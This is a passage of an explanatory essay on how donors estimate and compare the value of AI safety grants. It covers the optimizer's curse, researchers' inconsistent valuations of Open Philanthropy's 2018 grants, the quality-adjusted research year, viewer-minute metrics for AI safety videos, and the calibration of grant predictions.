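Comparing two alignment grants is somewhat safer than comparing either one with bed nets. Both grant estimates may start from the same guess that AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction. If the right figure is 1%, both estimates are ten times too high, but their order is unchanged. The curse comes from errors that differ between options, such as a guess about whether a particular research method will work. When the donor compares a grant with bed nets, the error about extinction is one of these, because it affects only the grant's estimate.

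### Is the danger from AI itself an overestimate?

People who rank threats to humanity are also choosing the highest of many noisy estimates. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, describes a survey in which AI experts put the chance of human extinction within five years anywhere from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. If donors greatly overestimate the risk from AI, they also greatly overestimate the value of every grant meant to reduce it.

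titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, tried to calculate how large this effect might be. In the simulation, a researcher examines 100 threats. Their true probabilities start at 1 in 10 million, and threats at least ten times as dangerous are a tenth as common. The researcher's estimates are typically off by a factor of 100 in either direction. In the median run, the threat at the top of the list looked about 60,000 times as dangerous as it really was.

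A reader, dan.pandori, replied that these settings fully explained the result. The true risks varied by a factor of only about 100, while the errors ranged over eight orders of magnitude. titotal tried again with more varied threats and smaller errors, and the median overestimate was still more than a factor of 100.

Another reader, Jack_S, correctly objected that the model assumes from the start that there are almost no highly probable threats. With titotal's original settings, there is about a one in a thousand chance that even one of the 100 threats has a true probability above 1%. Anyone who starts with that belief will conclude that a 10% estimate for AI is almost certainly a mistake, but people who worry about AI would reject the starting belief. titotal acknowledges that the assumed distribution is the most likely place for the argument to fail, and that nobody can check it against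 real extinctions.

The two also disagree about why so many people put AI near the top of the list. titotal suspects that an early overestimate spread through a close-knit community. Jack_S thinks that people such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, came to share the worry largely on the merits of the arguments. Averaging people's judgements removes much of the error only if Jack_S is right. The optimizer's curse is a fair reason to lower an estimate of the risk from AI, but nobody knows by how much.

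### Christian Smith's objection

Christian Smith worked at GiveWell for about two and a half years, mostly running its main cost-effectiveness analyses. In *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), he agreed that the curse should worry donors but thought the Bayesian remedy was usually unworkable. The remedy needs a prior and an error size, which an organisation can calculate if it has plenty of past estimates and accurate measurements of how the projects turned out, but almost no charity or foundation has such records.

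Donors can make up the missing numbers, but Christian Smith thought this made guesswork look more rigorous than it is. When he tried to estimate the chance that somebody will create a working computer copy of a human brain in his lifetime, he first answered 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, and settled on 1 in 1,000 as a compromise. He also criticised Karnofsky for calling his gut feeling a prior. Anyone who can describe a prior can put it into the formula, so if Karnofsky could not do the calculation, Christian Smith doubted that he had a prior. Karnofsky's advice seemed closer to ordinary critical thinking.

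A foundation cannot get the missing numbers from the estimates themselves, because their spread mixes real differences with errors. Suppose it has estimates for 30 grants, with a variance of 5. Real differences could account for 4 of that and errors for 1, or the reverse, and the foundation could see the same 30 estimates either way. In the first case, each estimate should keep 80% of its distance from the average, and in the second, only 20%.

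The prior's centre is just as uncertain when the options are very different. Commenting on titotal's simulation of 100 threats, Jim Buhler said he knows roughly what health programmes achieve, so he would distrust an extraordinary figure for a new one. But he doubted that he had any such expectation about how a project to prevent extinction should compare with the average health programme.

Christian Smith advised donors to prefer projects that look good under several models. Malaria nets do, because trials find that they prevent deaths, malaria tends to decline where people receive them, and separate studies show that their insecticide kills mosquitoes. He also recommended surveying experts, studying a subject until estimates of its probabilities feel less arbitrary, and funding some work with quick results to learn which models to trust. Finally, he suggested making society better able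 to handle unforeseen problems.

One reader argued that using several models and learning more doesn't escape the curse, because a donor who picks the project that the most models favour will tend to pick one that a few models favour by mistake. The reader added that the same advice would be equally good for somebody evaluating projects drawn at random, who isn't subject to the curse. Christian Smith replied that Bayesian methods are correct in principle but of limited use where people can't quantify what matters. He said that successful venture capitalists, for example, seldom use such calculations. The reader, a former intern at a small venture capital firm, recalled that it had used plenty of numbers, though cruder ones than charity evaluators use, and that nobody there had ever mentioned the curse.

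GiveWell told another reader in 2019 that it had looked for a way to correct its models for the curse and found nothing promising. Instead, it relied on scrutinising its estimates further. titotal is not fully convinced this is enough. One programme's estimate might still be much more uncertain than another's after the same scrutiny, and as far as titotal can tell, GiveWell would compare the two as if they were equally reliable.

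Christian Smith is right that the data needed for the formula are missing, and for alignment grants they will stay missing. But a donor who ranks grants by their unadjusted estimates is also making an assumption. The formula leaves an estimate unchanged only if its error is zero or the prior is infinitely wide, and neither is plausible for an alignment grant.

A donor can avoid stating an exact prior by asking which priors would change the decision. In the example of grants A and B, with the prior mean still at 1, B is the better choice only if the true values of grants have a standard deviation of more than about 2.4. The donor then has to judge only whether grants vary that much, which is easier, though for alignment grants the answer is still a guess.

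Coefficient Giving has another safeguard, which it calls worldview diversification. It divides its money among several sets of moral and factual assumptions and looks for the best grants under each, so that one enormous estimate cannot determine where the entire budget goes. Alexander Berger, now at Coefficient Giving, says the optimizer's curse is one of many reasons he finds this attractive. The split protects funding for health programmes from an inflated estimate for AI safety, but it doesn't reduce the optimizer's curse when choosing among AI safety grants.

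### No result to be disappointed by

In most fields, people eventually notice when the curse has affected them. The winning bidder in an auction is often the one who overestimated the prize the most, and soon discovers that it is worth less than they paid. The economist Isaiah Andrews told SciTechDaily that people often choose a programme because it did best in a trial, and that it tends to do worse when they try it again. No Lean Season, the Bangladeshi migration scheme, is an extreme example. An organisation that records enough of these disappointments can calculate the average shortfall and correct its next estimate. GiveWell's reviews of past grants could eventually provide such a record for health programmes.

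An alignment donor cannot build a track record that compares its estimates with actual impact. Suppose a foundation expects each of 50 grants to reduce existential risk by 1 basis point, but the true average is 0.1 basis points. Most of the grantees finish their projects and publish their papers, and the world probably survives. The foundation would see much the same results if its estimates had been right, so after 50 grants it knows no more than it did at the start about how far off its estimates tend to be. It may even have become more confident, because its grantees usually did what they had promised.

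titotal suggests a partial test. A group that ranks existential risks could try ranking dangers in a comparable field where somebody knows the true probabilities, and see how far its top estimates exceed them. The result would replace one guess in the formula with a measurement. However, the measurement would come from dangers common enough to have a known frequency, and the group's errors about an unprecedented catastrophe could easily be much larger.

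## Six researchers value Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants

An alignment donor who wants to shrink an estimate to account for its error has to know how large that error typically is, and can't learn this from the outcomes of past grants. Asking several well-informed people to each value the same grants twice gives a minimum for the error, because if two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong. The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried this in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants* (2022). He was looking for a quick way to value grants, but mostly learned how unstable such valuations are.

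### The grants and the question

Sempere chose six friends and colleagues who knew something about AI safety and whose judgement he trusted: Gavin Leech, Misha Yagudin, Ozzie Gooen, Jaime Sevilla, Daniel Filan and one who stayed anonymous. They valued all nine AI safety grants above $10,000 that Open Philanthropy made in 2018. Sempere's list of amounts omits one, which paid for scholarships for two researchers, Michael Cohen and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov. Open Philanthropy put that grant at about $159,000 over two years.

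| Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | AI safety research | $1,145,000 |
| Open Phil AI Fellowship | Support for seven PhD students | $1,135,000 |
| Ought | General support | $525,000 |
| Oxford University | Research on the global politics of AI | $429,770 |
| Wilson Center | AI policy seminars | $400,000 |
| Cohen and Krasheninnikov | Scholarships | about $159,000 |
| MIRI | Retraining programme for AI safety | $150,000 |
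| AI Impacts | General support | $100,000 |
| Stanford University | Machine learning security research | $100,000 |

The total is about $4.1 million. Open Philanthropy gives a slightly higher figure for the fellowship, about $1,245,000 over five years.

Participants estimated the counterfactual value of each grant, looking back from 2022. They gave their answers as ratios, such as "grant A is 2 to 10 times as valuable as grant B", which meant they were 90% sure the true ratio lay in that range.

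The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, where Sempere did this work, later explained the advantage of ratios in *Relative value functions* (2023). Suppose $1 is worth between 0.001 and 100 minutes of healthy life to an average person, and $5 is worth between 0.005 and 500 minutes. Someone who treated those ranges as independent would conclude that $1 has more than a one-in-three chance of being worth more than $5. But $5 is clearly worth nearly five times as much as $1. The uncertainty about how much healthy life a dollar is worth affects both sums equally, so it cancels out in the ratio.

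Two AI safety grants share much of their uncertainty, including any error about how dangerous AI is. But the ratio of their values does not show whether either grant was worth its cost, or even whether it did any good. If both did harm and one did three times as much as the other, the ratio would still be 3.

### The same person, asked twice

Each participant first used an app to compare grants two at a time, estimating how many times as valuable one was as the other. They then filled in a tree, comparing similar grants with one another and each group of grants with a year's work by Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher. In one completed tree, *Relative value comparisons within clusters* (2022), the Oxford grant is worth between 0.05 and 5 years of Christiano's work. One participant guessed that a year of his work lowers existential risk by 3 basis points. Together, these figures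 would make the Oxford grant worth a reduction of 0.15 to 15 basis points.

Sempere was very surprised by how often the two methods gave the same person incompatible answers. The five people who completed both produced 45 pairs of ranges, and in 19 of those pairs the ranges did not overlap. At least one range in each of those 19 pairs must miss the true value, so at least 19 of the 90 ranges (21%) were wrong, when only 10% should have been. The real share could be much higher, since two overlapping ranges can both be wrong.

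The software may have caused some of this. It combined each person's comparisons using a geometric mean, which doesn't work if a grant might have a negative value. But the raw answers conflict too. One participant thought the AI Impacts grant was 50 to 200 times as valuable as Ought's, and the Oxford grant 20 to 100 times as valuable as the AI Impacts grant. Multiplying the midpoints (on a logarithmic scale) makes the Oxford grant about 4,500 times as valuable as Ought's. When asked to compare those two grants directly, the same participant said 100 to 1,000 times, with a midpoint of about 300.

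In the completed tree, the Stanford grant is worth 10 to 100 times as much as Ought's, but one participant using the app valued Ought's at 1 to 50 times Stanford's. Both may be sincere opinions, or somebody may have entered a ratio upside down, much as someone swapped the two whipworm weights in the deworming estimate.

### Agreement after an hour's discussion

After seeing both sets of results, participants gave a best guess. One assigned 71% of the total value to the Oxford grant, which made up about a tenth of the money, and 21% to the scholarships for Cohen and Krasheninnikov. Many of the others also put most of the value in a single grant, though their figures differed. Participants widely agreed that several grants were close to worthless, but disagreed about whether some had done harm.

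About a month later, the group discussed the grants for an hour, and then each person divided roughly 100 points among the grants. One participant missed the discussion and read the notes instead. Sempere thought the final answers agreed fairly well, and noted that all six ranges for the Oxford grant overlap. The narrowest was 48 to 90 and the widest was 0.1 to 1,000. Another ran from −16 to 54, and the remaining three started between 20 and 41 and ended between 124 and 233.

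The six researchers' ranges do overlap, but only the values from 48 to 54 lie in all of them. The widest range would overlap with almost anything, and the one that starts at −16 includes the possibility that the grant did harm. A reader also found mistakes in the table of final answers. The group's combined range for the fellowship went down to −73, although no individual's range went below −2.4, and one researcher's range of 250 to 320 did not include that researcher's own median of 35.

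Sempere considered the agreement a weak sign of accuracy. In its favour, he cited Aumann's agreement theorem, which proves that rational people who share a prior and know each other's current opinions cannot keep disagreeing. Participants might have converged because they had learned the same facts, or because they had correctly worked out who knew most about each grant and deferred to that person. But they might also have given in to social pressure and groupthink. He suggested asking a second group to value the grants independently and comparing the results.

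The participants had also all received the same briefing, which included some of Sempere's own opinions. Some said they paid these little attention, and others found them useful. Sempere was not particularly worried that his opinions had anchored them, because he thought anchoring on an accurate opinion did no harm. A reader replied that Sempere would naturally think his own opinions accurate.

An hour's discussion is a good way to correct a mistake that one person in the room can spot, such as not knowing that a seminar series has ended. It is much less useful for judging whether AI governance research lowers existential risk, because nobody in the room has observed the outcome. The second group would show whether a persuasive member had swayed the first, but the two groups could easily share the same mistake if they came from the same small community.

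The whole exercise took 20 to 40 hours, or about three to five hours per grant. Sempere thought one or two people working full time could value every grant in the wider effective altruism movement this way. But for important decisions, he recommended spelling out how a grant is supposed to lower the risk and putting a number on each step.

### The Oxford calculation

He gave an example, using the Oxford group that received the 2018 grant, which is known as GovAI. The calculation covers all of the group's work, of which that grant paid for only a part. It multiplies the chance that somebody builds AGI (AI about as capable as people in every area) before 2030, the chance that this happens in Britain, the chance that the company DeepMind does it if so, and GovAI's effect on the chance of it going well. He put that effect at five percentage points, from 50% to 55%:

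0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.00162

That is a fall in existential risk of 0.162%, or 16.2 basis points. Sempere's post gives exactly half that, 0.081% or 8.1 basis points. Also multiplying by the initial 50% would produce his figure, but it would be a mistake, because the five percentage points are already the whole change in the chance of success.

He then replaced the four numbers with ranges. The software treats each range as a log-normal distribution with 5% of the probability below the range and 5% above it, and his code cuts the distribution off at 100%. The last column below gives each distribution's mean.

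| Input | Single figure | Range | Mean of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI before 2030 | 12% | 1% to 30% | 9.0% |
| Built in Britain | 30% | 10% to 50% | 25% |
| Built by DeepMind | 90% | 80% to 100% | 89% |
| GovAI's effect | 5 points | 0.1 to 10 points | 2.6 points |
| Fall in existential risk | 0.162% | | 0.052% |

The printed result, 0.52%, is ten times too high, possibly because of a misplaced decimal point. The median is lower than the corrected figure, at about 0.011%. Using ranges lowered the estimate by two thirds, mainly because Sempere had become less optimistic about GovAI's effect, though he wrote that it had raised the estimate about sixfold. He uses a third figure, 0.72%, when converting the result into dollars, and doesn't explain where it comes from.

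Sempere's conclusion that GovAI was an outstanding opportunity still holds. At the price he used, $100 million to $1 billion per basis point, the group's work is worth at least $110 million even at the median. But that depends on the inputs, especially the five points. He chose that figure mostly because Allan Dafoe, who had led GovAI, had become head of long-term strategy and governance at DeepMind. He called this very crude and said a better figure might be anywhere from under 0.5 to more than 5 points. One reader thought the estimate was too optimistic, and pointed out that it left out bringing people into the field, which is probably what GovAI does best.

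No outcome would have exposed these mistakes. GiveWell had an independent total to check its deworming work against, but nobody has one for these grants. Large uncertainty also makes mistakes harder to notice. Sempere saw that his two results differed by a factor of six, and wrote that a gap of about an order of magnitude should not be particularly surprising. The gap came from arithmetic mistakes, though he would have been right if it had come from uncertainty about the inputs.

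Still, readers can find these slips with a calculator because he published each step. If a participant gave the Oxford grant 71 points out of 100 without showing the steps, readers could not find a mistake just as large.

### From a forum comment to information theory

Six researchers had compared pieces of research in an earlier experiment, and four of them also took part in this one. Sempere (2022) explains in *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* that he had hoped to combine their answers into a standard of value. Forecasters could then have predicted how highly this trusted group would rate a new project, and funders could have paid accordingly.

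The 15 works ranged from a comment on an internet forum to "The Mathematical Theory of Communication", Claude Shannon's founding text of information theory. The researchers ranked them in fairly similar orders but disagreed enormously about how much more valuable one work was than another. Fin Moorhouse rated his top work about 10^5 times as valuable as his bottom one, while Gavin Leech's ratio was more than 10^12.

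Leech defended ratios of this size in the comments by comparing a stub of a wiki article with Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The stub had 100,000 times fewer readers, its subject was over 1,000 times less important, and it contained 1,000 times fewer new ideas. Together, these factors multiply to 10^11. Each factor is plausible by itself, but if all three are ten times too large, the product is a thousand times too large.

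Individual researchers also contradicted themselves. Misha Yagudin rated one work at twice the value of a second, the second at 100 times a third, and the third at twice a fourth. These ratings imply that the first is worth 2 × 100 × 2 = 400 times the fourth, but Yagudin rated it at 33 times when comparing the two directly. Leech tried to be consistent, but gave one pair a ratio of 10 when comparing them directly, while the ratio implied by comparisons with other works was 50,000.

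Sempere resolved such conflicts by taking the geometric mean of the different routes. If Yagudin had made only those four comparisons, the answer would be √(400 × 33), or about 115. Moss (2022), in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, proposed a statistical method. It can be done as a linear regression on the logarithms of the ratios, which finds the values that best fit all the comparisons. For these four it gives about 62. The regression also measures how inconsistent a person's comparisons are, which helps estimate error, but it doesn't show whether 33, 62 or 400 is closest to the truth.

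Linch Zhang, another participant, doubted that people have any useful intuitions about the value of research. Zhang said that most of this value comes from a few specific events, such as one funder making a better decision after reading a report, and that people who haven't looked into those events have little idea what the research was worth.

### Checking what grantees produced

Before either experiment, Sempere (2021) reviewed 23 grants in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*. The fund pools donations and gives much of the money to individuals. Sempere searched online for what each grantee had done in the two or more years since the award and compared it with the purpose of the grant.

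| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

He left out five more grants because of possible conflicts of interest. He described the success rate as 30% to 40%, but in his table 11 of the 23 grants met or beat expectations, which is 48% of the grants and 41% of the money. If all six grants with unknown outcomes had succeeded, the figures would be 74% and 76%. That is possible, because he followed up on some grantees with no online presence and found they had done work that was unpublished or hard to find.

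Sempere found the result a little disappointing, but thought it might mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. A reader thought instead that so many successes suggested it was playing too safe. Counting successes can't settle this, because a fund that hopes for a few enormous successes needs to know how large they are, which the categories don't include.

Robert Miles, who was given $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment, received one of the best ratings. His average views per video had grown from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere added that the videos' value depends on whether they produce researchers, donors or some wider change in society, which remained uncertain. Sempere kept most of the individual verdicts private because a harsh or mistaken one could hurt somebody who had taken a reasonable risk.

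Three years later, an outsider reviewed the same fund's grants and found one of $100,000 for a video game about the difficulty of building an AI that lets people switch it off. Almost two years after the award, there was no sign of the game. In the comments on *Review of past grants* (2024), the person who had evaluated the application agreed that, in retrospect, it was a bad grant. He also begged donors to the fund not to "expect any kind of rigorous analysis comparable to GiveWell's".

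Even if the game had been finished, its impact might have been hard to judge. Commenters discussed an existing game in which the player is an AI that makes paperclips. It had 450,000 players in its first 11 days, but one commenter thought it had had almost no traceable effect on AI safety. The grant's evaluator knew several people who had learned important ideas from it, and guessed that it had been worth more than $100,000.

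### Attempts since then

In 2024, the blogger Scott Alexander asked readers with experience in AI alignment to compare a wider range of things, measured in extra technical researchers graduating from a programme like MATS. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* reports 50 usable answers, with a median price of $125,000 per researcher, which Alexander rounded down to $100,000. At $125,000 per researcher, improving US policy on AI by five percentage points was worth $8.1 million, as much as 32.5 people making good explanatory videos. One reader thought this was far too low, because the government can impose binding rules on all the leading companies. Another replied that the answer depends almost entirely on what "five percentage points" means. The survey's definition made this clearer to the second reader, who would probably have chosen the video makers over the better policy.

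Some newer projects try to organise the information donors need. *We're building grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026) announced a public database of AI safety projects seeking funding, which would also collect signals of how much people trust each project. The organisers planned to test it by giving away $1 million in grants of $5,000 to $50,000.

The forecasting company FutureSearch has used AI systems to make such estimates. Its *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* (2026) covers 18 AI safety proposals, with three possible donations for each. As a proxy for impact, the company forecast whether outsiders would visibly use or support each project's work by the end of 2028. For the campaign group ControlAI, the test was whether 250 members of certain parliaments would sign its statements. The forecast was a 39% chance with no donation and a 70% chance with $1 million.

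All 54 forecasts cost $57, far less than six researchers' time, but estimates still differ. FutureSearch gave Claude three of the same questions for comparison. For the GPAI Policy Lab's plan to develop proofs of how an AI model was trained, Claude estimated a 28% chance of outside use without a donation, while FutureSearch's own system estimated 11%. In 2028 people will be able to see whether anyone used the work, but a donor will still have to decide how much that use lowered the risk.

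## Measuring what can be counted: research-years, viewing time and forecast milestones

The six researchers who valued Open Philanthropy's grants estimated an impact that nobody can observe. Other evaluators have used proxies they can count or forecast, such as years of research, minutes of video watched or milestones reached. Readers can check many of these numbers and have corrected some. The donor still has to decide how much a research-year or a minute of viewing lowers the risk.

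A proxy is useful only if raising it lowers the risk and this link survives once funders pay people to raise it. The number of malaria nets meets the first condition, because trials have shown that nets prevent deaths. Correlation alone is not enough. Even if the most careful AI companies publish the most safety papers, paying a careless company to publish more would not make it careful. The second condition matters because a measure tends to become less reliable when people treat it as a target, which is known as Goodhart's law. Evidence Action's surveys of its chlorine dispensers failed this condition because the people who supplied and collected the data wanted the programme to succeed.

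### Quality-adjusted research years

The Center for AI Safety (2023), in *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research*, valued three events held at NeurIPS, a large annual AI conference. The Center is a San Francisco nonprofit that does safety research and tries to draw other researchers into it. Its unit is the quality-adjusted research year (QARY). One QARY is 2,000 hours of work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability and at peak productivity, on adversarial robustness (making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them). The model adjusts other people's work to this standard:

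- **Role.** An hour of a professor's work counts as ten hours of a scientist's, and an hour of an engineer's or PhD student's as a tenth of one. After graduation, the average PhD student counts as 0.67 of a scientist, because some become scientists or professors.
- **Ability.** Someone twice as able as the average machine learning researcher counts double. The Center assumed average ability for everyone at these events.
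- **Relevance.** Research on trojans, which are hidden behaviours that somebody has planted in an AI model, counts ten times as much as adversarial robustness. Most other machine learning research counts for little or nothing.
- **Productivity.** Work done before someone reaches their peak counts for less.
- **Time.** Research loses 20% of its value for each year of delay.
- **Staying in the field.** The model multiplies future work by the chance that the person still works in AI.

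For each participant, the model adds up this work over the next 60 years:

QARYs = role × ability × ∫₀⁶⁰ (hours × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying) dt

It then subtracts what the same person would have produced without the event.

The cheapest event was a social with a budget of $5,200. In the model, it has about 312 guests on average. Many were professors, so the Center's totals imply that the guests were equivalent to about 670 scientists. The social supposedly raised the average relevance of their research from 0.206 to 0.257. Over 60 years, that comes to 670 × 60 × 0.051, or roughly 2,100 QARYs. Adjusting for productivity, time and leaving the field divides this by 14, which leaves 150. Most of the reduction comes from the time discount of 20% a year, which makes 60 years of research worth about 4.5. Dividing 150 QARYs by $5,200 gives 29,000 per $1 million.

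| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, a prize | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Imagined prize for making AI averse to power | $50,000 | 490 | 9,900 |
| One year of a very able scientist working on trojans | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Five years of a very able PhD student doing the same | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

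By these figures, a party is about 170 times as cost-effective as hiring a scientist. The Center for AI Safety did not recommend spending everything on parties, partly because a party cannot use much money. It called its assumptions "first-pass guesses" and said it had obtained most of them second-hand after "a short moment of thought".

The last two rows puzzled some readers, who asked how one year of funding could buy 84 research-years. The scientist's year counts tenfold for ability and tenfold again for work on trojans, which makes 100, and adjustments for time and productivity reduce this to 84. One reader asked where the weights for different roles came from. Someone replying on the Center's behalf defended valuing a scientist at ten times a PhD student because few students become scientists and other researchers cite scientists' work much more often, though citations are themselves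 a proxy.

Another reader went through the code and was surprised that a social would produce half a QARY per guest. The guest count was very rough and included anyone who had stayed for more than five minutes. The reader also noticed that the code divided the total change in relevance by 400 guests, though the model's average attendance was 312.

The change in relevance is the most important input, because the event achieves nothing without it. The Center had asked people with experience of the events what they thought participants worked on before and afterwards, and multiplied the answers by its own rating of each topic. A reader objected that he didn't know what these people based their beliefs on. The reply was that the guesses hardly affected the ranking, because they differed by only a factor of two between events, while the cost per participant differed by a factor of about 20. But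 the reader correctly pointed out that the ranking would change if one event had redirected 100 times as many people as another. The factor of two comes from the same guesses, so it can't show that errors in them wouldn't affect the ranking.

This input can at least be measured. The Center for AI Safety suggested comparing participants' publications before and after an event with those of similar researchers who did not attend. But this comparison wouldn't show how much each topic is worth. The imagined prize scores 25 times as high as the real one, mainly because the Center rates its topic as ten times as relevant as trojans. Someone who rated the topics differently could rank the same events differently. And if funders paid for QARYs by this formula, an organiser could earn a lot by persuading professors to attend for just six minutes.

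Even a perfect count of QARYs would measure only the amount of research on topics the Center favours. The model includes no estimate of how much a year of work on adversarial robustness lowers existential risk.

### Minutes of attention

Manifund's only public analysis of this kind measures attention. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, started with videos because views are public and easy to count. Marcus Abramovitch, who recommends grants for Manifund, did most of the work. The unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

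views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × message

The share watched was 33% unless a creator supplied better data. The audience weight is 1 for a person picked at random from the world, and could reach a billion for a video seen only by the US president. Fidelity measures how well a video conveys an important idea. The average video by Robert Miles, one of the Long-Term Future Fund's successes, is set at 1. The message weight runs from −1 to 1, depending on how closely the message matches what the evaluator wants people to hear.

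Abramovitch divided the total weighted minutes by the cost, after subtracting any income from advertising and sponsors from the cost. He counted the value of unpaid work as a cost, since creators could otherwise improve their scores by not paying themselves. Good channels produced about 150 to 300 weighted minutes per dollar. Paying people the average world wage of $6 an hour to watch would buy 10 minutes per dollar. A Super Bowl advertisement would buy about 8, or 24 if each American viewer counts as three.

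AI Species and Cognitive Revolution, which both earn money from their audiences, did best. AI in Context, a channel run by 80,000 Hours, also scored well, although one of its videos cost $126,000. Rational Animations had the most views but came eighth because it had spent about $4.4 million.

Within days, creators pointed out large errors in the data. Michaël Trazzi, a video creator who had asked for an AI safety GiveWell, said that the analysis had his TikTok viewing time wrong by a factor of about ten. With the correct time and Abramovitch's own estimate of the cost, Trazzi's unweighted result rose from 18 to 160 minutes per dollar. The analysis listed Miles as having spent $1 million to get 32 million minutes. Miles replied that he had received only about $300,000 and that his channel had 46 million minutes. He estimated another 97 million on Computerphile, a popular channel on which he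 explains AI. He calculated that the analysis had underrated him by a factor of 12 to 15. Chen answered that the $1 million was meant to include the value of Miles's unpaid time, which would explain part of that difference but not the missing minutes.

The weights are harder to correct. Trazzi's YouTube channel had a combined weight of 0.2. Cognitive Revolution's was 12 times as high, even for an interview it had republished from Trazzi. Trazzi proposed 2.7 for himself. Miles got an audience weight of 12, against 4 for Rational Animations, largely because nearly all of the roughly 50 people Abramovitch asked named Miles first. Trazzi thought this might only show that Miles had started earliest. Abramovitch encouraged readers to enter their own weights.

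Jeff Kaufman, a reader, questioned whether value is proportional to viewing time. He would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch for an hour, because a good video makes its most important points first. Abramovitch was unsure about that choice, but would prefer the hour if 5 or 6 million people watched it. Drew Spartz, who makes AI Species, said advertisers pay 10 to 100 times less for a view of a short video, which suggests that short videos have little influence on what people do.

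Whether one counts views or minutes watched matters a great deal for some channels. When Michael Dickens ranked them by views per dollar, Trazzi's TikTok account came first with 217, six times as many as the next channel. The earlier analysis did not find short videos among the most cost-effective, but Kaufman was right that this result follows from counting minutes.

A reader called lilly compared viewer-minutes to the number of bed nets distributed, rather than malaria cases prevented. The comparison is generous, because trials have shown that bed nets prevent malaria, while none has established what a viewer-minute does. The little evidence about viewers' behaviour does not show action rising with viewing time. A video by a small channel called Siliconversations asked people to email their political representatives, and it led to more than 2,000 emails from about 80,000 views. Rational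 Animations made a video with the same campaign group, ControlAI, that had 1.4 million views and apparently led to far fewer emails. Trazzi, who reported both results, acknowledged that the larger audience might later do useful things that nobody can trace to the video.

Surveys can get a little closer to the outcome. The Existential Risk Observatory, which publicises the danger from AI mainly through newspapers and magazines, asked people for their views before and after they saw its material. Its founder reported in the comments that 22% changed their minds about whether AI threatens humanity's existence and did not change back. This measures belief, so a donor would still have to guess how the belief affects what people do. 80,000 Hours thinks an hour spent watching its videos could be worth between 1/300 and 1/3 as much as an hour spent reading its website. That hundredfold range is larger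 than most of the differences between channels, and the value of an hour of reading is also unknown.

Abramovitch and Chen did not want the analysis to cause large shifts in funding, and Abramovitch was slightly worried about Goodhart's law. Such figures have nevertheless been used to argue for spending. Mox, a community space in San Francisco, advertised a three-month paid fellowship for 20 video creators by saying that each dollar buys about 120 viewer-minutes. A fellow who wanted a good score could stretch a ten-minute video to 20 minutes. If people still watched a third of it, the viewer-minutes would double without anybody learning more.

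### Open Philanthropy scores its own predictions

Counting works only after a grant has produced something, but a funder can also forecast what a grantee will do and check later. Open Philanthropy's staff often attach predictions to their grant proposals, such as a 70% chance that a charity will have staff in two more European countries by a certain date. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports that staff had made 2,850 predictions by March 2022, across all the foundation's areas from farm animal welfare to AI. Of the 1,345 that were due, staff had marked 382 as true and 361 as false.

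Good forecasters should be well calibrated, which means that events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

| Stated chance | Predictions scored | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 42 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 73 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 60 | 40% |
| 40–50% | 151 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 130 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 94 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 83% |
| 90–100% | 8 | 63% |

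Open Philanthropy's staff were reasonably well calibrated except when they felt almost certain. But somebody who answered 50% every time would also have been well calibrated, because about half of the events happened. The Brier score is useful for distinguishing the two. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, so lower is better. The staff's average was 0.217, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%.

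In a talk that June, *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (2022), Prieto split the score into three parts:

0.004 (miscalibration) − 0.037 (resolution) + 0.250 (uncertainty) = 0.217

Resolution measures how well forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. When half the events happen, its maximum is 0.25, so the staff achieved about 15% of what was possible. They had spent seconds or minutes on most forecasts. For comparison, the forecasting site Metaculus averaged 0.150, though on different questions and with forecasts that people could update.

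Even the 0.217 may overstate how accurate the forecasts were. The person who wrote a prediction usually also judged whether it had come true, because they were in contact with the grantee. Staff could therefore choose easy questions or give themselves the benefit of the doubt, perhaps without noticing. Many overdue predictions had no score, and those were not a random sample. Some predictions also concerned Open Philanthropy's own behaviour, such as an 80% chance that it would want to renew a grant, which a forecaster could help bring about by recommending the renewal.

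Prieto was "personally very scared of Goodhart's Law". The score would be easy to improve without learning anything more about the grants. If staff had added one near-certain prediction for each of the 743, such as "the grantee will still exist next week", the average would have fallen to about 0.11. Prieto also noted that good foresight does not guarantee good decisions, because the score gives trivial and important events the same weight. A correct prediction that a think tank will hire an analyst counts as much as one that a law will pass.

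These records give a donor a measured error for one step of the estimate, which the valuations of the 2018 grants lacked. They show how often grantees reach their milestones when staff expect them to. Only 13% of the predictions were about events four or more years ahead. Prieto found those about as accurate as the rest, possibly because staff avoid long-range questions that look hard. Some philosophers argue that accuracy over a few years is little evidence of accuracy about the far future.

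### Forecasts with and without the money

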